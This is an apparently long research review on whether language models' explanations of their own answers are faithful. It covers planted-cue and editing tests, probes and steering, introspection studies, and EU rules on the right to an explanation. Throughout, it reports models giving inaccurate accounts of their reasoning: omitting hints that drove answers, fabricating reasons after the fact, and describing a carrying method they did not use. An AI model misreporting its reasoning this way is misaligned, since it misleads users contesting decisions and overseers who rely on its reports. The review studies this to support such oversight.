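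In one experiment, Tapwal and colleagues showed the judges swapped labels, collected their verdicts, and then revealed the correct labels. With an ordinary prompt, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. When the prompt made the judge first write notes with quotations and then score the summaries using only those notes, 5% to 22% changed.

The judges may have been reacting partly to being corrected. By the study's own measure, the wrong labels alone hardly moved verdicts under the ordinary prompt towards the summary the labels favoured. A second message repeating the first labels would show how many verdicts change just because there is a follow-up.

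Ties also complicate the comparison. Without labels, a tie was the right verdict, but the ordinary prompt almost never produced one, while the prompt with locked notes did so 82% to 94% of the time. Ties can't explain the whole improvement, though. A third prompt, which named the criteria without locking any notes, also usually produced ties without labels, yet after the correction, 76% to 82% of its verdicts still changed.

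Tapwal and colleagues also report that the judges rewrote their explanations when the verdict stayed the same. They give an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations with and without labels. That average is hard to believe because, under their formula, it implies a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, and two texts about the same summaries should normally have a positive one. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines.

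Another experiment padded one of the summaries with redundant text. Under the ordinary prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations then used language that suited the padding, such as treating length as detail. Naming the criteria in advance raised this to 48% to 70%, and locking the notes lowered it to 15% to 26%. A list of criteria may just give the judge more respectable words for a preference it already has. The study covers only summaries and small models and reports no confidence intervals, so the exact percentages may not hold for other judges.

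### Editing or cutting the reasons

If the model writes its reasons before its answer, the tester can change the reasons and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

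Zaman and Srivastava used the filler test on explanations that had already failed the planted-cue test. They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and had the model answer again. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and with the black squares it changed in 60% for a small Llama model. Many of these explanations affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

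They also tried removing a reasoning step from the model itself, by adjusting its weights to make it unlearn the step and then asking for a direct answer. This method works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. This is a generous standard, because an explanation needs only one such step to pass, and a longer explanation has more chances.

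If editing the explanation changes the answer, the answer depended on the text, but we still don't know why the model wrote that text. The sentence about the missed deadline would pass the editing test even if the spelling mistakes had prompted the model to write it. The stated reasons may also be right when the answer stays the same. For example, a model that can add two numbers without writing anything down will give the same total after someone deletes its working, yet the working may still describe how it added them. The test doesn't work when the model gives its answer before the explanation, because editing the explanation can't change an answer already given.

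Replacing the reasoning with three dots also makes the prompt strange, and that alone may change the answer. A fairer edit in the shop example would replace the sentence about the deadline with one about the hospital stay, which the model might have written anyway. *Thought Branches* (2025) does something similar by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points. The results can show whether a hint acts early, when the model frames the question, or late, when it weighs the evidence, or adds a small bias throughout.

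### Reasons that leave out the hint but carry its effect

Zaman and Srivastava mainly argue that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, so it may be accurate but incomplete. To support this, they measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasons.

The refund example shows how the measurement works. Let x be the prompt with correct spelling and x′ the same prompt with mistakes. Let t and t′ be the reasons the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of REFUSE. Then

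direct effect = p(x′, t) − p(x, t)

indirect effect = p(x, t′) − p(x, t)

The direct effect is how much p changes when we add the spelling mistakes but keep the original reasons. The indirect effect is how much p changes when we keep the correct spelling but substitute the reasons the model gave for the misspelled version. If p(x, t) is 0.20, p(x′, t) is 0.30 and p(x, t′) is 0.65, the direct effect is 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 45. In this case the spelling mistakes act mostly through the reasons, even though the reasons may never mention spelling.

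When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The indirect effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. Most of the effect was generally direct when the hint was hidden metadata that gave the answer away, while more of it passed through the reasons when the hint was the black squares. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the reasons written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

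So the stated reasons often help produce the answer, and an explanation's failure to mention a hint is weak evidence that the model made up the reasons afterwards. But it doesn't help the customer to learn that her spelling mistakes led to the refusal through a sentence about the deadline. If she would have got the refund without the mistakes, the explanation is incomplete because it omits the one thing she could have changed, and it doesn't name what produced the answer.

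Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is weaker. They sampled 128 replies per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k switched answers would come with reasoning that mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% for a small Gemma model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose when the hint was the black squares or the metadata.

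They read the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint all along and only sometimes mentioned it. But the chance of at least one mention grows with k however the mentions arise. If each reply independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. If each reply has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one mention is still under 2%. Different rates of mention per reply could therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat ones. In any case, a customer normally gets only one explanation.

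### Asking the model what would change its answer

The shop can also ask the model for the smallest change to the request that would reverse its verdict. The shop then makes that change, submits the new request in a fresh conversation and checks whether the verdict reverses. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used an early version of this procedure and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

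Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues ran the test on ten open conversational models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and, in a second task, decided whether one sentence follows from another. Each model gave a direct answer, edited the text to reverse that answer, and then labelled the edited text. The table gives the share of edits that reversed the model's answer, averaged over three ways of prompting for the edits.

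| Task and model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence inference, Llama | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence inference, Qwen | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This is good evidence for self-explanations from larger models, at least on simple tasks. But the gain levels off. On the film reviews, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 90.0%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter one.

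In one of the three prompting methods, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only a few of those. Its edits matched the evidence that people had marked more closely than the edits from the other two methods. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this method makes explanations look better while making them less faithful, but their table shows mixed results. Compared with the plain prompt, the method raised the success rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in 9, and the average rose slightly, from 61.8% to 62.9%. The rate fell on both tasks for every Qwen model with at least 14 billion parameters. So with larger models, a more human-looking explanation can be less faithful, but this isn't true in general.

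A successful edit shows that a change is enough to reverse the answer, but a different or smaller change might have reversed it too. In Kalyvas and colleagues' example, the model changes the description of a film from dull, predictable and failing to engage its audience to engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. That would reverse almost any classifier's answer, and we still don't know which of the three complaints mattered. In the refund example, the model could correctly predict that a request on day 28 would succeed without mentioning that better spelling would also have worked.

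The test may also measure a model's skill at the task rather than its ability to identify what caused its answers. For example, anyone who understands film reviews can rewrite a negative one as positive without knowing how the model classifies them. To check, a tester could have a second model write the edits and see whether they reverse the first model's answers just as often.

Lanham and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models producing less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks. Both findings can be true because a larger model can answer more questions without writing anything down, so cutting its reasoning changes fewer answers, but it may also be better at judging which edit would reverse a verdict. A claim that a new model is "more faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

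### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation of one refusal should help a reader predict how the model would respond to a slightly different request. Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, using follow-up questions written by language models. Such questions can easily test something the explanation doesn't cover. In one of their examples, the model's explanation for why a hummingbird weighs more than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader can't predict the answer without knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

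Chen and colleagues also measured predictions only with the explanation, so their scores don't show how well a reader would have done without it. Mayne and colleagues measured both. If A is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and B the share with it, their score is

(B − A) / (1 − A)

If a reader gets 70 of 100 predictions right without the explanation and 80 with it, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 mistakes, so the score is 33%.

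Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from real records on topics such as heart disease, income or staff turnover, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models made the predictions. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. The models gave their answers and explanations in random order, so these scores combine replies that gave the answer first with replies that gave the explanation first.

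The score varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers on both sides were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

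Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them, though some may have guessed wrong beforehand too. In the income cases, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and it provides no evidence that their explanations concealed a social bias in those cases.

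Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in Qwen3-32B's answers. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the actual score was 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for about 22 points of the gap to a perfect score, and the other 42 come from the explanations or from the predictors' failure to use them.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 models, explanations from other models scored 31.7% and their own scored 35.9%, so another model's explanation provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in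 people, whose reported reasons often matched the guesses of someone who hadn't been there.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar overlap in questions about short passages. Reasons written before the answer improved predictions of a model's answers by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards improved them by only about 3 to 4. But Llama's reasons also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own. Much of what a predictor learns from such reasons is therefore about the passage, and only some is about the model.

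The test can also miss a hidden cause. In the refund example, "Refused because the request came after 30 days" would help a reader predict many of the shop's other decisions, even if spelling mistakes caused this refusal. The effect of spelling lowers the score only if the other requests differ in spelling. Before relying on a good score, the shop should check whether its test cases vary in the features it is worried about.

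People may also gain much less from explanations than language models do when predicting a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models doing the same kind of task, with explanations from three models, gained about 15 to 31 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the strength of the predictor and the type of explanation.

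Hong and Roth's volunteers also wrote down how they reached their guesses. They tended to do well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

The jump in confidence is worrying for anyone who shows explanations to staff or customers, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. The volunteers always saw the version with the explanation second, and people may feel surer of a guess after thinking about it for longer. Giving half of them a second look without an explanation would separate the two effects.

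## Comparing explanations with the computation inside the model

The tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. They can show that spelling mistakes changed a verdict and that the explanation didn't mention them, but they can't show what the network computed instead of the steps in the explanation. Researchers who can read the network's internal numbers can sometimes find out. Developers can read these numbers in their own models, and anyone can read them in a model whose weights are public, but a shop that rents a hosted model usually can't.

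### Activations, probes and steering

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, in each layer of the network. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations in the last layer determine how probable each possible next token is.

A linear probe is a simple formula for estimating something from the activations. In the refund example, a researcher could take several hundred requests and record the activations just before the model starts to reply, along with the verdict that followed. The probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results, with the multipliers chosen so that the total is high for approvals and low for refusals. If the totals also separate approvals from refusals among new requests, the activations contained information about the verdict before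 the model wrote anything.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a probe tests whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably tell which language a customer wrote in, even if the language didn't affect her refund.

Steering tests whether the model uses what a probe finds. The researcher adds the probe's pattern to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the verdict changes. A related method, patching, copies activations from one run into another.

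### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found that it does two calculations in parallel. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates a total near 92. The other determines that the total ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

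When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same two calculations. The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9, using something like a memorised table. But the trace shows that the model made an estimate instead of carrying the 1.

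The outside tests would have trouble catching this false explanation. Someone who believes it will correctly predict the model's answers to other sums, because the method it describes and the one the model uses both give the right total. The explanation does little harm to someone who only needs the sum, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

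Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different kinds of learning. The model learned to add by whatever method worked in training, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and people write about carrying the 1. The same could happen with refunds, since people who turn down a late return usually write about the deadline.

The researchers traced the calculation by building a replacement model that imitates part of the original using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often match something a person can name, such as "ends in 5". They followed the connections between the active features, then checked the result by altering some of those features in the original model. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps the model predict the year of a journal citation from the volume number. When they replaced it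 with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The trace is therefore good evidence that the model estimates, but weaker evidence that it never carries. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes another way of adding, found in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers along a helix and appear to add them much as one turns the hand of a clock. On a clock with ten hours, for example, nine hours after 6 is 5. If one of these models explained that it had carried the 1, the explanation would probably be wrong too.

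Sometimes the explanation does match the trace, even when it comes after the answer. In another case, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain on her right side, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the signs suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace showed that features for preeclampsia contributed to the answer, although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

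### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer is settled before it writes its reasons. They asked five chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the model's activations at that final colon.

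Their probe is the difference between two averages:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

μ_yes is the average of the activations at the colon over the training questions that the model went on to answer yes, and μ_no is the same average for no. A new question gets a high score if its activations point in a similar direction to w. The researchers measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random question the model answers yes scores higher than a random question it answers no. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

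They also removed the written reasoning, or replaced it with reasoning for the opposite answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed. These figures are averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning first | AUC of the probe | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
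| Logic | +9.7 points | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |
| Social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | +9.4 points | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |

On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the probe predicted the model's answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning. The probe seems to have detected which answer the model was leaning towards, and not just which answer was correct. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe's AUC for that model was 0.988. A probe that detected only real anachronisms would have scored far lower, because so many of the model's answers were wrong. This inference wouldn't hold if most of the answers counted as wrong were replies that the software couldn't read.

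The results on logic puzzles are harder to interpret. The probe did poorly there, which suggests that the model hadn't yet worked out the answer. But removing the reasoning changed only 6% of the answers. Perhaps the model can solve many of these puzzles when it has to answer, in which case the answer was neither fixed in advance nor dependent on the written reasoning. The removal test also used only answers that were originally correct, and it left worked examples with reasoning in the prompt, which may have helped the model.

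To find out whether the leaning affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the models' activations at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they also pushed the activations equally far in random directions unrelated to w. Pushing along w changed more answers in all 20 combinations of model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. The share of answers that changed depended on the strength of the push. The comparison with random directions is essential because strong random pushes eventually changed about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were reduced to guessing.

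The steered models often wrote bad reasoning. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible changed its answer and supported the new one by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In another, a model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

Another language model sorted the reasoning behind a sample of 200 changed answers. It labelled 47 as false statements that supported the wrong answer, 40 as true statements that didn't support it, and 108 as having both faults. It labelled the other five as sound, which should have been impossible, and when it sorted the sample again it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Cox and colleagues argue that a model must still be reasoning well to invent a premise that fits its answer. That may be true of the 47, but more than half the sample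 was incoherent, and incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the changed answers probably came from damage to the model.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final line to separate the two effects.

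### When the reasons come first but don't decide

The probe results support Turpin's suggestion that a model may already lean towards an answer before it writes its reasons. Asking the model to write its reasons first therefore doesn't guarantee that they determine the answer.

This limits what the editing test can show. Wrong reasoning changed 68% of the answers about anachronisms, even though the models had rarely needed the written reasoning to reach those answers. A successful edit therefore shows that the written reasoning can change an answer, but not that the model relied on it to reach the original one.

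Other evidence suggests that answers aren't always fixed so early. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports tests in which a probe did no better than guessing the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. A probe that succeeds so late may just be detecting the next word. That wouldn't explain the result from Cox and colleagues, because the word after their colon began the reasoning. Still, a good probe score alone isn't enough to show that a model "knew" its answer halfway through a chain of thought.

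Writing out the reasoning can also produce activations that help the model reach the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from runs with written reasoning into runs that answered directly. On average, 17% of the copied activations recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Reasoning models may depend more on what they write. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one such model, gpt-oss-20b, and their probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models mostly decide on their answers within the chain of thought. That is encouraging for anyone who can see the whole chain, but the evidence comes from a single model, and a different steering method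 might have changed more answers.

### Training a model to report its own computation

Models may learn to explain themselves by imitating human explanations. Developers could instead train them on correct accounts of what they computed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took these accounts from experimental results. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A", and ran each question again without the hint. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. In another task, the copy had to predict the effect of patching activations from one sentence into another.

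| Prediction about Qwen3-8B, fully correct | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Effect of patching activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. Training corrected most of this error. Training also worked better on a copy of the same model than on a different model, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

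The trained copy could do well on the hint task in a simpler way, by answering the question as if the hint weren't there and comparing its answer with the hint. A copy of Qwen would be better at this than Llama because it has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes as the original. The prediction would be just as useful to the shop, but the copy would have made it by rerunning the decision rather than observing it.

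In a third task, the models described what a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B responds to. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained copy scored 76.2 and two closely related models scored about 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. Reusing the description of the most similar known feature gave a score of 58.5. So the explainer doesn't have to be a copy of the model it explains, but it helps if the two work similarly inside.

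The trained explainers could also explain features they hadn't seen and, less well, raw activations. But Li and colleagues trained for each task separately, and the hints always had the same form, so these results don't show that a model trained on hints would mention a customer's spelling. The question also names the hint, so the person asking must already suspect it. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings people must always check such reports against more rigorous methods.

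Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied something closer to the shop's problem. They trained models to make choices by giving particular weights to different attributes, then asked the models to report those weights. In a refund system, a model might report that lateness counts twice as much as price. Because the weights came from training, the researchers could check the reports against them. The models reported their weights accurately, and further training improved the reports. Some of the improvement carried over to decisions the models hadn't learned through this fine-tuning. Like a planted-cue test, though, a list of weights covers only the influences that someone thought to include.

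### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can also check a model's report against a known right answer by adding something to its activations and asking whether it detects the change. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025). To get a pattern for a concept such as text in capitals, he subtracted the model's activations for an ordinary prompt from its activations for a prompt in capitals. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

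Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary commercial models never claimed to detect one. The successful reports came before the injection had influenced the text, so the models can't have inferred it from their own output. But he warns that the models may have made up everything else in those replies, such as descriptions of how the thought felt.

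He also inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked about it afterwards. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he repeated this after injecting the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it answered that the word was intentional. Unlike the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen, the model seems to have based its answer on a trace of its earlier state, but planting a false trace made the answer wrong.

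Other researchers have found the same basic ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and concludes that the ability develops largely during the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), researchers trained a model with only 7 billion parameters to report injected concepts, and it correctly named "volcano", which hadn't appeared in its training.

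In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on large open models. The models could often detect that something had happened without reliably identifying the injected concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A customer who is refused a refund needs an explanation that gives the actual reason. It wouldn't help them if the model detected an influence on its decision and then gave the most common reason for refusing refunds.

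### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) offers an account of why some internal information is available for explanations and some isn't. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates, by averaging over a thousand prompts, which words a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write, now or later. In Claude models, the lens often revealed steps that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider". When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

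On 50 similar questions, such exchanges produced the expected answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For a typical concept, the patterns that the lens finds account for only about 6% to 7% of the variation in activations, but they largely control what the model can report. When the researchers asked the model to think of something and name it, exchanging these patterns put the new item among the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they exchanged everything else.

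Another experiment shows that a model can correctly report a pattern without using it in its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the patterns for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

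Asking a model what it noticed may not reveal what influenced its answer. For example, a model could correctly report that a customer's message was full of spelling mistakes, while the mistakes affected its verdict through a part of the network that the model doesn't use to produce the report. In that case, changing what the model says about spelling would not change its verdicts.

The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. Exchanging concepts worked poorly for small numbers, perhaps because the model handles them elsewhere or because the lens represents them badly.

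They also found that training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. When they removed the concepts that training had added to its activations, most of the improvement disappeared. A developer who trains a model to give better explanations may therefore also change its decisions, and would need to measure both again afterwards.

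## What laws and users expect from an explanation

Most people who receive an explanation can't inspect the model or rerun their case. They get a few sentences, and whether those are good enough depends on how they want to use them.

### Five uses for an explanation

Only some uses of an explanation require it to be faithful.

| Use | What the reader needs | Does the explanation have to be faithful? |
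|---|---|---|
| Understanding a decision | The main factors, in plain words | Yes, though it can leave out minor causes |
| Contesting it | The reasons on which the decision stands or falls | Usually |
| Changing the outcome | A change that would really reverse the decision | It can ignore the model's workings, but the predicted change must be true |
| Auditing the system | Evidence of how it treats many different cases | No, because an auditor can test the system directly |
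| Trusting it to the right degree | A way to tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones | No, a well-calibrated probability would do |

Contesting a decision is the hardest of these to classify. Suppose the customer whose spelling led to the refusal is told only that she missed the deadline, and sends proof that she was in hospital. If the shop runs the case again, the model may refuse again and give a different reason, so her proof gains her nothing. But if the shop's rule is that a manager must approve the refund once the customer has answered the stated reason, she gets the refund even though the explanation was unfaithful.

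That rule holds the shop to the reasons it gives, however those reasons were produced, but it protects her only partly. She can't complain about a cause she doesn't know about, which matters a great deal if the hidden cause is her nationality rather than her spelling.

A language model's explanation of its answer often leaves out some of the causes. An auditor with access to the system therefore learns more by changing one detail in a thousand cases and seeing whether the answers change than by reading a thousand explanations. The auditor can still use the explanations to choose which details to change.

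### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. The main ruling on what this information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

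A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet gave her an explanation that was easy to read but apparently wrong. It told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested very good credit, while the actual profiling had led to the opposite result.

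An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

The Court of Justice didn't adopt that list, but held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. A company must explain even a complicated system. If the company had told CK one result and used another, it would have to explain the difference.

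The Court recognized this right because people can't effectively express their view of an automated decision, or contest it, unless they understand what led to it. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in an introductory recital, but the Court held that Article 15 itself provides a right to one. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

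The Court suggested that the Austrian court might find it enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed her result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no binding force, states that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used "and how", whereas the key paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data.

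The judgment doesn't discuss language models, so applying it to self-explanations requires interpretation. On a natural reading, a self-explanation wouldn't be enough by itself. It could easily be concise and intelligible, but under the words "actually applied" it would also have to match how the decision was made, and the model's own text is weak evidence of that. A company that forwarded the text without checking it could end up in Dun & Bradstreet's position, with a readable account that doesn't match the real decision.

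The Court's suggestion about varying the data suits language models better, because a company can change a detail, rerun the case and report what happened. But a model that samples its answers may not give a clear yes or no. If removing a missed payment raises an applicant's chance of approval from 20% to 60%, it is misleading to say she would have been approved without it. A company could report the two percentages, though the judgment does not settle whether that would be enough.

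It is also unclear how much human involvement takes a decision outside these rules. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter or end a contract. By analogy, a decision may still count as automated if an employee signs whatever a language model recommends.

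Our headphones refund probably isn't significant enough to qualify, but the small sum alone doesn't rule it out. CK's contract cost only €10 a month, and the Court didn't treat that as an obstacle.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

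This right is broader than the GDPR's because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, but narrower because it covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and university admissions. Refunds aren't listed, and critical infrastructure is listed but excluded from the right. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same one.

It is hard to tell whether Article 86 already works in practice. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force a few days earlier, kept that date except for provisions with their own dates. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. These uses include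 credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

But Article 86 may have little to apply to, because Article 6, which classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. One can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, or that being listed in Annex III is enough for Article 86.

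Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it says the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before December 2027 only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Every system in use in autumn 2026 falls into this group. If "operators" has its usual meaning in the Act, which includes organisations that use a system, someone refused a loan today may have no claim under Article 86, even though that article formally applies. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

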